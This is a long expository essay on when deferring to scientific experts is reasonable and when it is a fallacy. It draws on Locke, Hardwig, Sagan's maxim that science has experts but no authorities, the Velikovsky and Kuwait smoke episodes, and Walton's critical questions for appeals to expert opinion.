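# Appeal to Authority in Science: When Deferring to Experts Is Reasonable and When It Is a Fallacy

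## Why scientists and the public rely on other people's word

An appeal to authority is an argument that a claim is true, or probably true, because a particular person or body asserts it. Most of what scientists and the public believe about science rests on such arguments, although logic textbooks list them among the fallacies. Philosophers have therefore tried to work out when relying on authority is good reasoning and when it is a mistake.

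A person might read a cancer specialist's statement that laetrile, a substance once promoted as a cancer treatment, does not cure cancer. The reader has not seen the studies or their data, and might not be able to judge either. The philosopher John Hardwig used this example in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) to ask whether such a reader knows that laetrile fails or only has a correct opinion.

### The terms and the bare argument

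The specialist supplies testimony, which is anything another person asserts as true, in speech or writing. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more necessary to human life than reasoning from testimony. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers accept that people learn from testimony but disagree about how and when.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who knows far more truths about a field than most people and can use that knowledge to answer new questions in it. Someone who is only slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is therefore not an expert, and neither is someone who knows many facts but cannot apply them. Reputation is not part of the definition, so a person whom everyone considers an expert may not be one. A novice lacks the training to judge a claim in the field directly, so scientists are also novices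 outside their own fields.

Deference means believing a claim because an expert believes it, without judging the evidence oneself. *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority* (Hansen, 2006) reconstructs the views of the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who contrasted deference with concurrence. Someone who concurs with a physician has their own reasons and would hold the same opinion if the physician did not, while someone who defers holds it only, or mainly, because the physician does. An authority is a source whose word people treat as settling a question regardless of other reasons, and Carl Sagan's maxim is that science has no authorities in this sense.

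In its barest form the appeal to an expert runs:

- E is an expert in field F.
- E says that P, where P is a claim in F.
- So P is probably true.

The argument from expert opinion to P is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but further information can overturn it. It is not deductively valid, because honest, competent experts are sometimes wrong, so its premises can be true while P is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such arguments as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. They are also ordinary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) groups inference from expert opinion with generalising from a sample and reasoning to the best explanation.

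Adding a premise can weaken an argument from expert opinion, but it can't make a valid deduction invalid. If the reader learns that the laetrile specialist owns shares in a rival drug, or that most other cancer researchers disagree, the conclusion loses much of its support even though the original premises are still true. Goldman gives an everyday example. A driver sits in a parked car with eyes closed and hears a stranger call out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver can reasonably believe the stranger until he looks up and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton later turned the ways an expert's word can fail into a list of questions for evaluating it.

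Hardwig argues that an expert's word deserves weight when a question both requires long, systematic investigation and can be settled by it. Someone who has done that work is less likely to be mistaken than someone who has not, and is likely to be less far off when mistaken. In a field where years of study bring no one closer to the answer, this argument gives no reason to prefer the opinion of people who have studied the question.

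### Locke's complaint

The textbook name for the fallacy, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). In book IV, chapter 17, Locke listed four kinds of argument that people use to win assent, or at least to silence an opponent. In the *ad verecundiam*, named after the Latin word for modesty or a sense of shame, a disputant cites a man of learning, rank or power, and the opponent gives way because contradicting such a man would look proud and insolent. A second kind demands that the opponent accept a proof or produce a better one, and a third presses the opponent with consequences of the opponent's own principles. Locke thought only the fourth kind, which draws its proofs from the foundations of knowledge or probability, was instructive.

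Locke objected that deferring to an authority proves nothing. If I keep quiet out of respect, I show good manners but don't settle the disputed question. He allowed that modesty might make a person readier to receive the truth, but held that the truth itself has to come from proofs and arguments.

In *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam* (1997), the argumentation scholar Jean Goodwin distinguishes three kinds of authority by what people call those who fail to follow them. A soldier who ignores an order is disobedient. A patient who ignores a prescription is imprudent and is likely to stay ill. The person in Locke's passage who contradicts an eminent man is impudent, and the penalty is humiliation. Goodwin concludes that Locke was describing the authority of dignity, which differs from the authority of command and from that of expertise.

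People confuse these forms in practice. In one of Goodwin's examples, a client seems to agree with a lawyer or doctor on a course of action but then does something else, having been too embarrassed to object. The client mistook the professional's authority of expertise for the authority of dignity. Modern textbooks use Locke's label, *ad verecundiam*, in yet another sense. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, which Goodwin quotes, calls an appeal to an acknowledged authority within that authority's own field "in many cases perfectly legitimate" and reserves the label for appeals outside that field.

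Locke objected to more than bullying. Three chapters later he lists authority as one of four wrong measures of probability, and says it keeps more people in ignorance or error than the other three together. Here he blames people who, without being shamed into it, adopt the opinions of their friends, party or country on no better ground than the supposed honesty, learning or number of those who hold them, and he says they would do better to toss a coin.

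Locke's reasons for distrusting authority are not equally strong. Learned men can err, but this shows only that their word is not proof, which a defeasible argument doesn't require. It doesn't show that their word is no better than a coin toss. He is on firmer ground in pointing out that passion and interest tempt eminent men like everyone else, and that people can come to hold any opinion, however absurd, by relying on authority. A method that would have made the same person believe one thing in Christendom and another in Turkey is a poor guide to what is true. Even so, Locke did not reject testimony. He thought no rational person could refuse to believe that Julius Caesar had lived in Rome, which we know only from other people's reports.

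Locke also saw that most people could not follow his advice. They spend their lives working, he wrote, and lack the means to make experiments and the time and books to collect other people's findings. He answered that everyone has some spare time and should use it to inquire into the most important matters, by which he meant religion.

### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

Even with spare time, people could not check all the science they believe for themselves, as Hardwig explains in his paper. He lists things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular harmless-sounding type, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these, but life is too short to do it for all of them. There is too much evidence, and much of it takes years of training to understand.

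Hardwig asks whether a person can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence for it. Suppose an expert has investigated a claim, and a novice knows none of the evidence but has good reason to think the expert investigated it properly. Hardwig holds that this gives the novice good reason to believe the claim. He adds, more contentiously, that the novice still has no *evidence* for it. He argues that learning about the expert does not strengthen the case for the claim, and that a chain of people relying on each other must end with somebody who has the evidence itself.

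That last claim is open to dispute. Finding out about E adds nothing to the total case for P, but it does add to N's case, since specialists would be less likely to say that laetrile fails if it worked. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that the disagreement depends on how one defines evidence. The rest of the paper requires only that N's reasons depend on E's, which seems safe.

Someone who relies on an expert may not have done the research, may lack the competence to do it, may be unable to tell whether the expert's evidence is any good, and may not even understand it. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He could not master freshman calculus, and he suspects that he could never acquire the evidence for relativity, however hard he tried, but he believes the theory anyway. He argues that if such beliefs are irrational, then a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society are irrational,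 and its members become less rational as the society learns more. He considers this conclusion absurd.

Hardwig's paper is well known for its conclusion that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Anyone can learn enough to stop depending on some experts, but he argues that a person who tried to do this in every subject would end up with beliefs that were cruder, less informed and less tested than the ones they gave up, and so less rational. He traces the ideal of studying a subject for oneself to Immanuel Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, and calls it romantic. A novice may raise objections, even good ones, but only people with the relevant training can tell whether an objection is good. Hardwig makes an exception when the novice has grounds to suspect the expert of bias, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a novice than to a fellow expert,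 who can test the argument. Where the best experts disagree, he thinks the novice should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis.

### The same dependence among scientists

Scientists also depend on experts in this way, rather than knowing everything at first hand. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics article in *Physical Review Letters*, submitted in May 1983. It was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors. They had fired a beam of high-energy photons into a hydrogen chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center to measure how often it produced charmed particles, which are short-lived and leave brief tracks.

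William Bugg, a University of Tennessee physicist and one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five regional groups to analyse the data, measuring about 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 involving charm. One group, with 40 physicists and technicians, handled about a third of the data and spent about 60 person-years on it. That adds up to about 160 years of work for one person, not counting the other four groups' analysis.

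Bugg said that no single university or national laboratory could have run the experiment, and that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was reached. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have done the experiment, and neither group could have built the machines. It would not have made sense for one physicist to do everything alone, since Bugg expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years.

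Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, though only five of the 42 articles on particles and fields that the journal printed in three months of 1983 had a single author. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, makes the same point about present-day research in general, where gathering and analysing the evidence often takes more time or money than any one scientist has. Scientists on smaller projects depend on others too. They rarely repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong, and Hardwig notes that most of the footnotes in a scientific article are appeals to authority. He thinks the exposure of a fraud horrifies researchers so much because it reminds them how much of their own work relies on results that they have not checked and could not check.

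This makes it hard to say who knows the result. Suppose one researcher has established *m* and another has established *n*. A third takes *m* on trust and infers *o* from it. A fourth takes both *n* and *o* on trust and derives *p*. Nobody in the group has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig argues that unless we deny that cooperative science produces knowledge, either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the group knows *p* and no individual member does. He slightly prefers the second option because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what it knows and have the evidence for it. Others still hold that the individual is the knower. Kappel, in *Believing on trust*, proposes a way for beliefs held on trust to count as justified and as knowledge.

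### How blind the trust is

A novice can check up on an expert by asking other experts. A patient can ask several physicians about the local cardiologists, and someone curious about the effect of mass media on voters can ask a political science department who has done the best work. Hardwig says such checking extends and refines the novice's reliance on experts without ending it. In a second paper, from 1991, he called such trust "at least partially blind".

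Goldman takes "blind" trust to imply that a novice cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert, which would amount to a kind of scepticism. He replies that novices can sometimes find evidence about which expert to believe. But the 1985 paper explicitly says that the deferring novice is rational. This is easiest to reconcile with the other paper's phrase "partially blind" if the stress falls on "partially". The patient has reasons for trusting the cardiologist, but cannot inspect what those reasons rest on.

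The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides the field into reductionists, who say that a hearer needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think a speaker reliable, and non-reductionists, who say that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. The entry counts Hardwig among the non-reductionists. His novice does need good reasons to think that the expert has done the work, but those reasons are mostly a referral, a reputation or a degree certificate, which are themselves the word of other people. Few beliefs about particle physics would pass the reductionist test in its strict form.

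Hardwig ended the 1985 paper worrying that if rationality itself rests on trust, some cherished values come under threat, including individual autonomy and responsibility, equality and democracy. He left that problem for another occasion, but one of the beliefs he began with illustrates it. Whether nuclear power plants are safe enough is partly a question for engineers and partly one for voters. Hardwig's rational voter defers to the engineers on the engineering, but has no independent way to tell whether they have also answered the voters' part of the question without saying so.

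## Sagan's distinction between experts and authorities

The American astronomer Carl Sagan spent much of his life explaining science to people who, like Hardwig's voter, had to take most of it on trust. His advice to them sounds like the opposite of Hardwig's. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), he writes that arguments from authority carry little weight because authorities have made mistakes and will make more. He adds that perhaps a better way to say this is that "in science there are no authorities; at most, there are experts."

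Sagan doesn't define "expert" or "authority", but expertise depends on what a person knows, while authority depends on how others treat what that person says. An astronomer predicting an eclipse is an expert, and she is also an authority for any listener who thinks the matter is settled because she said so.

### The maxim and its background

The sentence about experts comes from the chapter "The Fine Art of Baloney Detection", where it is third in a list of nine tools for sceptical thinking. The first two are independent confirmation of the facts, wherever possible, and open debate on the evidence by "knowledgeable proponents of all points of view". Later tools include thinking up several hypotheses, putting numbers on things, and asking whether any observation could show a claim to be false. Sagan adds that sceptics must have the chance to follow the reasoning and repeat the experiments.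 He therefore explains what should settle a question as well as what should not, and he wants the debate to be between people who know the subject.

The chapter's second list, which names fallacies, includes the argument from authority. Sagan's example is the argument that voters should re-elect President Richard Nixon because he had a secret plan to end the war in Southeast Asia. Since voters could not judge a secret plan on its merits, the argument amounted to trusting Nixon because he was President. (The story of the secret plan goes back to the 1968 campaign, before Nixon held the office, so Sagan's wording is off, but his point about secrecy still holds.) The example shows what is wrong with accepting a person's position in place of evidence, but it has little bearing on experts. Nixon was not reporting a finding in a field he had studied, and no outsider, expert or otherwise, could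 check the plan. A cancer specialist who says that laetrile fails has studied the question, and other specialists can look at the data.

Sagan was blunter in a passage from *Cosmos* (1980), reproduced by Today in Science History, that gives science two rules. The first is that there are no sacred truths, that scientists must examine all assumptions critically, and that "arguments from authority are worthless". The second is that they must discard or revise whatever is inconsistent with the facts. In the 1995 book, he calls mistrust of arguments from authority one of the great commandments of science, but adds that scientists do not always obey it because they are primates and given to dominance hierarchies.

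The idea is much older than Sagan. The Royal Society, Britain's oldest scientific society, has the motto *Nullius in verba*, which it translates as "take nobody's word for it". Some popular histories render it as "nothing in words", which the philosopher Greg Dawes calls a mistranslation. The words come from a line of Horace. In the translation Wiktionary gives, the poet is not bound to swear to the dictates of any master, and becomes a guest wherever the storm drives him. Horace was refusing allegiance to any master, but he could still listen to them.

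The Society's English version of its motto is impossible to follow literally. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Nullius in verba*, says that the motto looks "wildly hypocritical" at first glance, because the Society also holds lectures and publishes journals. In the seventeenth century a Fellow could bring a new microscope or prism to a meeting and show everyone present what it did, but hardly any modern result can be demonstrated this way. The Society itself explains the motto more modestly than its translation suggests, as the Fellows' determination to withstand the *domination* of authority and to check statements by experiment.

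### The argument and its premises

Sagan never lays out his argument step by step, but most of it is in the book:

- Authorities have been wrong before and will be wrong again.
- The truth of a claim about nature does not depend on who makes it.
- Science has ways of testing claims that do not depend on anyone's rank.
- So nobody's word settles a scientific question.

Experts and authorities both make mistakes, so a tendency to err cannot distinguish them. Sagan names Kepler, Newton, Darwin, Mendel and Einstein as people who made serious mistakes, and all of them were experts. His list also doesn't show how common such mistakes are. A reader who judged experts only by their famous blunders would count the misses and forget the hits, which is the reverse of a fallacy Sagan describes in his chapter. To show that an expert's word is worth little, Sagan would have to say how often experts are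 wrong about questions of a given kind, and how often readers would be wrong without them.

Whether a claim is true does not depend on who makes it. Sagan objects to dismissing a minister's criticisms of evolution on the grounds that she is a known fundamentalist, and he says that Newton's religious and social motives have little bearing on whether Newton was right. However, the speaker's identity can still give a listener reason to believe a claim, just as a thermometer's reading is a good reason to think that a room is warm even though the thermometer doesn't make it warm.

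Sagan himself relies on the distinction between experts and authorities. He attacks companies that pay distinguished scientists to endorse products. He also describes Healthy Buildings International, a firm that took millions of dollars from the tobacco industry and whose technicians complained in 1994 that senior executives had faked data on cigarette particles in the air. He expects readers to trust such sources less once they know about the money, which makes sense only if a scientist's word would otherwise give them some reason to believe a claim.

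Sagan's argument depends mostly on the premise about testing. His best example is the physicists Joseph Taylor and Russell Hulse, who tested Einstein's general theory of relativity on a pulsar, which is a rapidly rotating neutron star, and the dense companion star that orbits with it. If the theory is right, the two stars should give off gravitational waves, and their orbits should slowly change as a result. Einstein's reputation did not exempt the theory from testing, and Taylor and Hulse did not know in advance how the measurements would come out. The theory passed, and they won the 1993 Nobel Prize in Physics. High standing can even attract tests. The chemist Harold Urey, another Nobel laureate, told Sagan that in his seventies he met increasingly concerted efforts to prove him wrong.

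Sagan's appeal to anonymous refereeing is less convincing. As he describes it, authors do not know who is reviewing their papers. This lets a junior referee criticise a famous author safely, but it doesn't stop the referee from being impressed by the name on the paper.

Scientists also sometimes stop testing claims. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reviewed Sagan's book for The New York Review of Books in January 1997, recalls that respected geneticists in the 1930s described changes in organisms that were caused by the environment and disappeared only slowly over later generations. Geneticists set these observations aside once they had firmly rejected the inheritance of acquired characteristics. The accepted theory made the experiments look pointless, so no eminent person had to forbid them.

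Rank may not decide the outcome of a test, but judging the outcome takes competence. Sagan writes that scientists, however august, must prove their case "in the face of determined, expert criticism". With these qualifications, Sagan is right that a scientist's word alone does not settle a question if the scientist can be wrong and other people can find out.

### No evidence, weak evidence or evidence that is never final

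Sagan's remarks are consistent with at least three views of how much an expert's opinion counts as evidence. It might be no evidence, weak evidence, or evidence of any strength, even very strong, that further findings can always overturn.

Sagan's practical advice treats the word of experts as evidence, although *Cosmos* calls arguments from authority "worthless". He writes that anyone who wants to know the date of the next solar eclipse will do much better with scientists than with mystics, since scientists can predict one to the minute a thousand years ahead. He recommends vitamin B12 for pernicious anaemia and inoculation against polio, and most readers who follow this advice are taking somebody's word. He also accuses people of inconsistency if they prepare for the worst that a military enemy could do but ignore scientific projections of environmental danger because these are not "proved".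 Ignoring the projections would be consistent if the word of experts were no evidence.

The phrase "carry little weight" suggests that expert opinion is weak evidence. This may well be true for the people Sagan has in mind at that point in the chapter, scientists examining a new idea with the data in front of them, because a colleague's opinion adds little to what they can see for themselves. But his argument does not show that expert opinion is weak evidence for a reader who lacks the data.

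In his sentence about experts, Sagan denies that anyone has the standing to end a discussion, but he does not say how much weight expert opinion deserves. He offers the sentence as an improvement on the one about "little weight". The book as a whole therefore fits the view that expert opinion is evidence but never final, although Sagan does not take the earlier sentence back. This is the only one of the three views that his argument supports. His premise about testing even counts against the other two, because if specialists' claims have to survive tests that ignore rank, the surviving claims are more likely to be true. A textbook from Oklahoma State University similarly treats physics and chemistry as clear cases of fields where appeals to authority are sound, because researchers there agree on how to prove things. Sagan does not say whether a listener should also let the expert's belief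 replace their own reasons, as defenders of preemption hold.

Some readers have taken the maxim in its most extreme sense. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, quotes it on his website and adds that "we all know not to trust the experts". A column in Jewish World Review uses Sagan against people who say that the science is settled, that 97 percent of scientists agree, or that we must listen to the experts. Ellerton (2016), in *Whose word should you respect in any debate on science?*, describes deniers of climate science, including the Australian senator Malcolm Roberts, using the Royal Society's motto in the same way. The column is right that no percentage of scientists puts a question beyond dispute, but that does not mean their agreement is no reason to believe them. Under Sagan's maxim, climate scientists are not authorities but they are still experts, and the senator would have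 to answer their expertise with evidence.

### Velikovsky

In his 1950 book *Worlds in Collision*, the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky proposed that Jupiter had somehow produced a planet-sized comet that passed close to the Earth several times about 3,500 years ago. He claimed that these encounters parted the Red Sea for Moses and stopped the Earth's rotation when Joshua commanded the sun to stand still, and that the comet then settled into a nearly circular orbit and became Venus.

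In *Heaven and Hell*, an episode of the *Cosmos* television series, Sagan (1980) answers Velikovsky's theory with evidence rather than by saying that astronomers rejected it. He mentions that Velikovsky was a psychiatrist, not an astronomer, but does not use this as an argument. He grants that collisions happen throughout the solar system, and says that the problem is with large and recent ones. The planets are so small compared with the distances between them that a comet would have a negligible chance of hitting one within a few thousand years. Jupiter is almost all hydrogen, while Venus is rock and metal with very little hydrogen, and Jupiter has no energy source that could throw out a planet. A passing comet could not stop the Earth from turning, and if it did, nothing would start the Earth turning again at about one rotation every 24 hours. Geologists find no sign of worldwide floods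 and eruptions at the date Velikovsky gave, and Babylonian astronomers had observed Venus in its present orbit before he said it existed. Sagan concludes that the ideas are "almost certainly wrong".

Sagan had made the case at greater length in a paper for a 1974 symposium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The site velikovsky.info summarises the paper as a list of ten problems. *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977), a review of the symposium volume in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, judged Sagan's paper the easiest of the three physical science critiques for a non-scientist to follow. Even so, the reviewer found the validity of its arguments "not immediately self-evident", and also weighed the reply from Velikovsky's supporters, which did not seem good enough to rescue the book. Sagan had given physical reasons rather than relying on his rank, as his maxim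 requires, but an educated reader still had to judge partly by how well each side answered the other.

When Velikovsky's book came out, some other scientists, including leading astronomers, threatened to boycott the textbooks of its publisher, Macmillan, which then transferred it to Doubleday. Hayton (2012), in *Velikovsky's Worlds in Collision*, quotes George Sokolsky, who had read only magazine excerpts, accusing scientists of growing as dogmatic as theologians. Velikovsky's defender Ralph Juergens, in *Minds in Chaos*, calls the boycott a partially successful attempt at suppression. Both men were hostile to the scientists, but Sagan also criticized the scientists' conduct, although he thought Velikovsky wrong on nearly every point. In a passage of the *Cosmos* book quoted in velikovsky.info's *Carl Sagan*, he says that the attempt by "some who called themselves scientists" to suppress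 Velikovsky's work was worse than the errors in it.

Sagan's two positions are consistent. A threat to a publisher's textbook sales is no reason to think that Venus did not come from Jupiter. It uses scientists' standing to keep a claim from readers, which is similar to Locke's complaint about learned men shaming their opponents into silence.

### The smoke from Kuwait

Eleven years after *Cosmos*, Sagan made an expert forecast that failed. In January 1991, Iraqi forces were occupying Kuwait, and people feared the troops would set fire to its oil wells. King Hussein of Jordan had warned that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming. According to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), Sagan replied in the *Los Angeles Times* on 30 January that the king was wrong and that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere. He said it might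 also drift over India, disrupt the monsoon and bring famine.

The forecast rested on more than Sagan's reputation. He and his colleagues had proposed in 1983 that smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", and one of them, Richard Turco, adapted the method to burning oil. Zimmer (1992), writing in *Discover* magazine, explains that Turco estimated how much oil might burn, how much smoke it would make, and how high the smoke would rise as its black particles absorbed sunlight and warmed, a process called self-lofting. Turco concluded that a good deal of smoke might reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. The Middle East could then cool by as much as 5 degrees on average, and since some early estimates were that the fires would take three years to put out, new smoke would keep replacing what the air lost.

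Other people with relevant experience disagreed before the wells were burning. The Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded* quotes Larry Flak, an engineer who coordinated oil companies' efforts to control blowouts. He expected the fires to burn at most one to two million barrels a day and thought the environmental consequences would be "not that great". Some atmospheric scientists also doubted that the smoke would affect the monsoon.

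Iraqi forces lit the wells about two weeks after Sagan's article appeared. The atmospheric scientist Peter Hobbs later reported in *Science* that the smoke had neither warmed nor cooled the globe. Tom Sullivan of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory told the Dallas Morning News that smoke would have to rise seven or eight miles to cause a nuclear winter, and that in Kuwait it never got above three or four. The smoke was less black than scientists had expected, so it absorbed less heat and did not lift itself higher. The monsoon rains did not weaken. Flak's forecast was not very accurate near the fires either, since the sky over the Persian Gulf was black at noon and temperatures fell by 4 to 6°C.

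Those last figures come from Sagan's own account of the failure in *The Demon-Haunted World*. He remarks that his earlier books tended to recount the occasions when he was right, then lists five when he was wrong. Four concern other planets and moons. For example, he first guessed that the atmospheric pressure on Venus was several times the Earth's, when it is many tens of times higher. The fifth concerns the Kuwait smoke, where he also admits, "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations."

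This was the more serious mistake by Sagan's own standards. His maxim already allows for failed forecasts, but in the same book he praises the error bar, the mark on a graph that shows how far off a measurement might be, and asks readers to imagine a society in which every political speech and television commercial came with one. Newspaper readers could not rerun Turco's calculation, but Sagan could at least have told them how much the result depended on how black the smoke was. Without a clear statement of the uncertainty, they were more likely to treat him as an authority.

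### The reader who cannot run the tests

In The New York Review of Books, Lewontin objects mainly that Sagan's maxim works only inside a specialty. He agrees that young scientists within a narrow field constantly challenge their elders, and that this mostly serves the truth. But outside their own fields, he writes, scientists "have no choice but to accept the claims of authority", without knowing how solid the grounds are. He asks whom he should believe about quantum physics if not the physicist Steven Weinberg, or about the solar system if not Carl Sagan. He worries that Weinberg and Sagan may in turn believe what Richard Dawkins and E. O. Wilson tell them about evolution, because he thinks Dawkins and Wilson make unsupported claims. On this view, the public has to rely on authority to get the science that Sagan offers as freedom from authority.

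Lewontin had seen this difficulty himself in 1964, when he and Sagan defended evolution before a large audience in Little Rock, Arkansas. One of their opponents was a biology professor at a fundamentalist college who had deliberately taken his doctorate in zoology at the University of Texas, whose department was known for supporting evolution. The audience voted for the creationists. Sagan's maxim correctly implies that none of the debaters' degrees settled the question, but this left a listener who could not assess fossils or genetics with qualified people on both sides contradicting each other.

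Sagan anticipated this problem and gives his best answer in a later chapter. A student needs roughly fifteen years of mathematics before starting on quantum mechanics properly. If a shaman demanded fifteen years of preparation before anyone could question his doctrine, most people would suspect a fraud. Sagan says the difference is that people can see that quantum mechanics works even if they don't understand it. They can compare its predictions with the measured colours of light that each chemical element gives off, or with the behaviour of lasers and microprocessors. He would test the shaman the same way, by checking whether his cures outnumber those from a placebo.

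Sagan then quotes the philosopher Morris Cohen, who wrote in 1931 that most untrained people can accept the results of science "only on authority". By endorsing this passage, Sagan accepts Lewontin's premise. But Cohen argues that institutions differ in how they treat doubters. Some invite everyone to study their methods and suggest improvements, while others regard a request for proof as disloyalty. Cohen compares scientific claims to credit notes that are "always redeemable on demand".

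The comparison needs some care, because the ordinary holder of such a note cannot redeem it without years of training. The holder is protected because other people can redeem it and have reasons to try, as Urey's younger rivals did. Sagan's maxim is therefore of some use to readers who cannot run the tests, since they can ask whether rivals are free to check a claim, whether anyone has done so, and how earlier predictions of the same kind turned out.

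The answers are easy to find for eclipses, but readers of Sagan's article on Kuwait had no long record of forecasts about burning oil fields to check, and the decisive test came only after the wells were on fire. Until then, they had to decide whether to trust an astronomer who had done a calculation or an engineer who had flown over many blowouts.

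## When an appeal to authority is a fallacy

Newspaper readers in January 1991 could not check Sagan's calculation about the smoke from Kuwait, but they could have asked whether other scientists agreed with it. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton based a method on such questions. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), he tried to explain when an appeal to an expert is reasonable and when it is a fallacy, and he later revised his answer several times.

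### Walton's six questions

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of argument with blanks in place of the particulars. Walton first published one for expert opinion in 1989. The version in the 2008 handbook that he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno is close to the bare appeal to an expert: E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A, and E says that A is true, so A is true. Walton treats this argument as defeasible, and he wants listeners who accept its conclusion to remain ready to question the expert. *On a razor's edge*, one of his later papers, gives six critical questions for this purpose:

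- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: does A belong to the field that E knows?
- Opinion: what exactly did E say, and does it imply A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: do other experts agree?
- Backup evidence: what evidence does E's opinion rest on?

If a listener asks one of these questions and nobody can answer it adequately, the argument no longer supports A. An adequate answer restores that support until someone asks another question.

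An appeal to authority is most clearly a fallacy when the supposed expert isn't an expert in the subject. In the 1940s, Soviet officials treated the agronomist Trofim Lysenko as the country's leading authority on heredity. Lysenko rejected genetics and owed his position largely to Stalin's support, so his word was no reason to think genes did not exist.

An appeal to authority can also be a fallacy when a real expert speaks outside their field. In the 1980s, the astronomer Fred Hoyle claimed that the London fossil of *Archaeopteryx*, an early feathered relative of birds, was a forgery. Museum scientists found fine cracks that ran through the feathered areas and matched on both halves of the stone, which a forger could hardly have produced.

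An appeal to authority can fail because it misreports what a reliable expert found. Hemilä and Chalker (2021), in *The Long History of Vitamin C*, complain about a review article that cited several trials as failing to show that vitamin C works against colds. But the summary of one of them, a large 1972 trial, reports a statistically significant difference between people who took the vitamin and people who took a placebo.

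Walton assesses an expert's personal reliability by asking whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. He did not disclose that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers were paying him.

A speaker may also cite one expert and leave out those who disagree. *On a razor's edge* uses the example of the Getty kouros, a marble statue of a youth that looks ancient Greek. The J. Paul Getty Museum bought it in 1985 after a geologist concluded from the marble's weathering that its surface was old, but several art historians thought it was a fake. A visitor who heard only about the geologist would not have known about the dispute.

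An appeal to authority can pass all the other tests and still fail the one about evidence. From the 1950s, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs because he thought a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Spock was an expert in his own field, and many colleagues agreed with him, but he had not tested the advice. Later studies showed that sleeping face down greatly raises the risk of sudden infant death.

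These appeals fail in two ways. Lysenko's lack of expertise, Hoyle's change of field and the misreported trial each make a premise of the scheme false. Wakefield, the geologist and Spock were qualified and were understood correctly, but there was a reason not to accept the claim on their word. The philosopher John Pollock called such a reason an undercutter. An object that looks red is probably red, but someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on it can no longer conclude this from its appearance, although the object may still be red. Similarly, Wakefield's payments did not show that the vaccine was harmless. Researchers had to establish that by comparing large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

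### Who has to supply the answers

In 2001 Reed asked Walton whether a diagram of an argument could include the critical questions as statements. Walton could not see how, because some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others defeat it only if the questioner has evidence. He and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon later built this difference into Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments. In Carneades, the person who cites an expert must show, if asked, that the expert's opinion rests on evidence. A listener who suspects that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, must give evidence for the suspicion.

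This division is sensible in most conversations, since otherwise anyone could defeat any appeal to authority by asking whether the expert is honest. It is less helpful when somebody is hiding the answer. A journalist exposed Wakefield's payments only in 2004, and until then a suspicious parent would have had no evidence of them.

Even when nothing is concealed, answering the questions takes a good deal of knowledge. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists what a novice would need to know: how scientific fields divide, what credentials are worth, what follows from a technical statement, what other experts think, and what counts as evidence in the field. Novices may rarely be able to tell a good appeal from a bad one, but they do not need all six answers to spot a bad one, because one bad answer is enough and some answers are much easier to find than others. For example,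 a novice can find out that Hoyle was an astronomer without knowing anything about fossils.

### Using an expert to end a discussion

Walton counts only some faulty appeals to authority as fallacies. Politicians and news magazines often cite "experts" without naming any, but this may just be carelessness. He is most critical of arguers who treat an expert's word as beyond question. People tend to give experts too much credit, and an arguer can exploit this by making anyone who raises a doubt look presumptuous, much as in Locke's complaint about learned men.

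This last failure can occur even when the expert is honest and competent, because a speaker can cite such an expert to silence people who have good questions. The pragma-dialectical school, founded by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, made this kind of misuse central to its account of fallacies. They treat argument as a discussion in which two parties try to settle a disagreement by reasoning, and define a fallacy as a move that breaks one of the rules for such a discussion.

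An appeal to authority can break three of their rules. Suppose a nurse tells new parents to lay their baby on its stomach, and they ask why. If the nurse says only that Dr Spock recommends it and refuses to say more, the nurse breaks the rule that people must defend their claims when asked. If the nurse asks who they are to contradict a famous doctor, the nurse breaks the rule that arguments must be relevant, because the remark works on the parents' embarrassment and has no bearing on the baby's safety. The third rule is that an argument must follow a suitable scheme and apply it correctly. The nurse breaks it by citing Spock's opinion when the question calls for a different kind of argument, or when the appeal cannot survive criticism.

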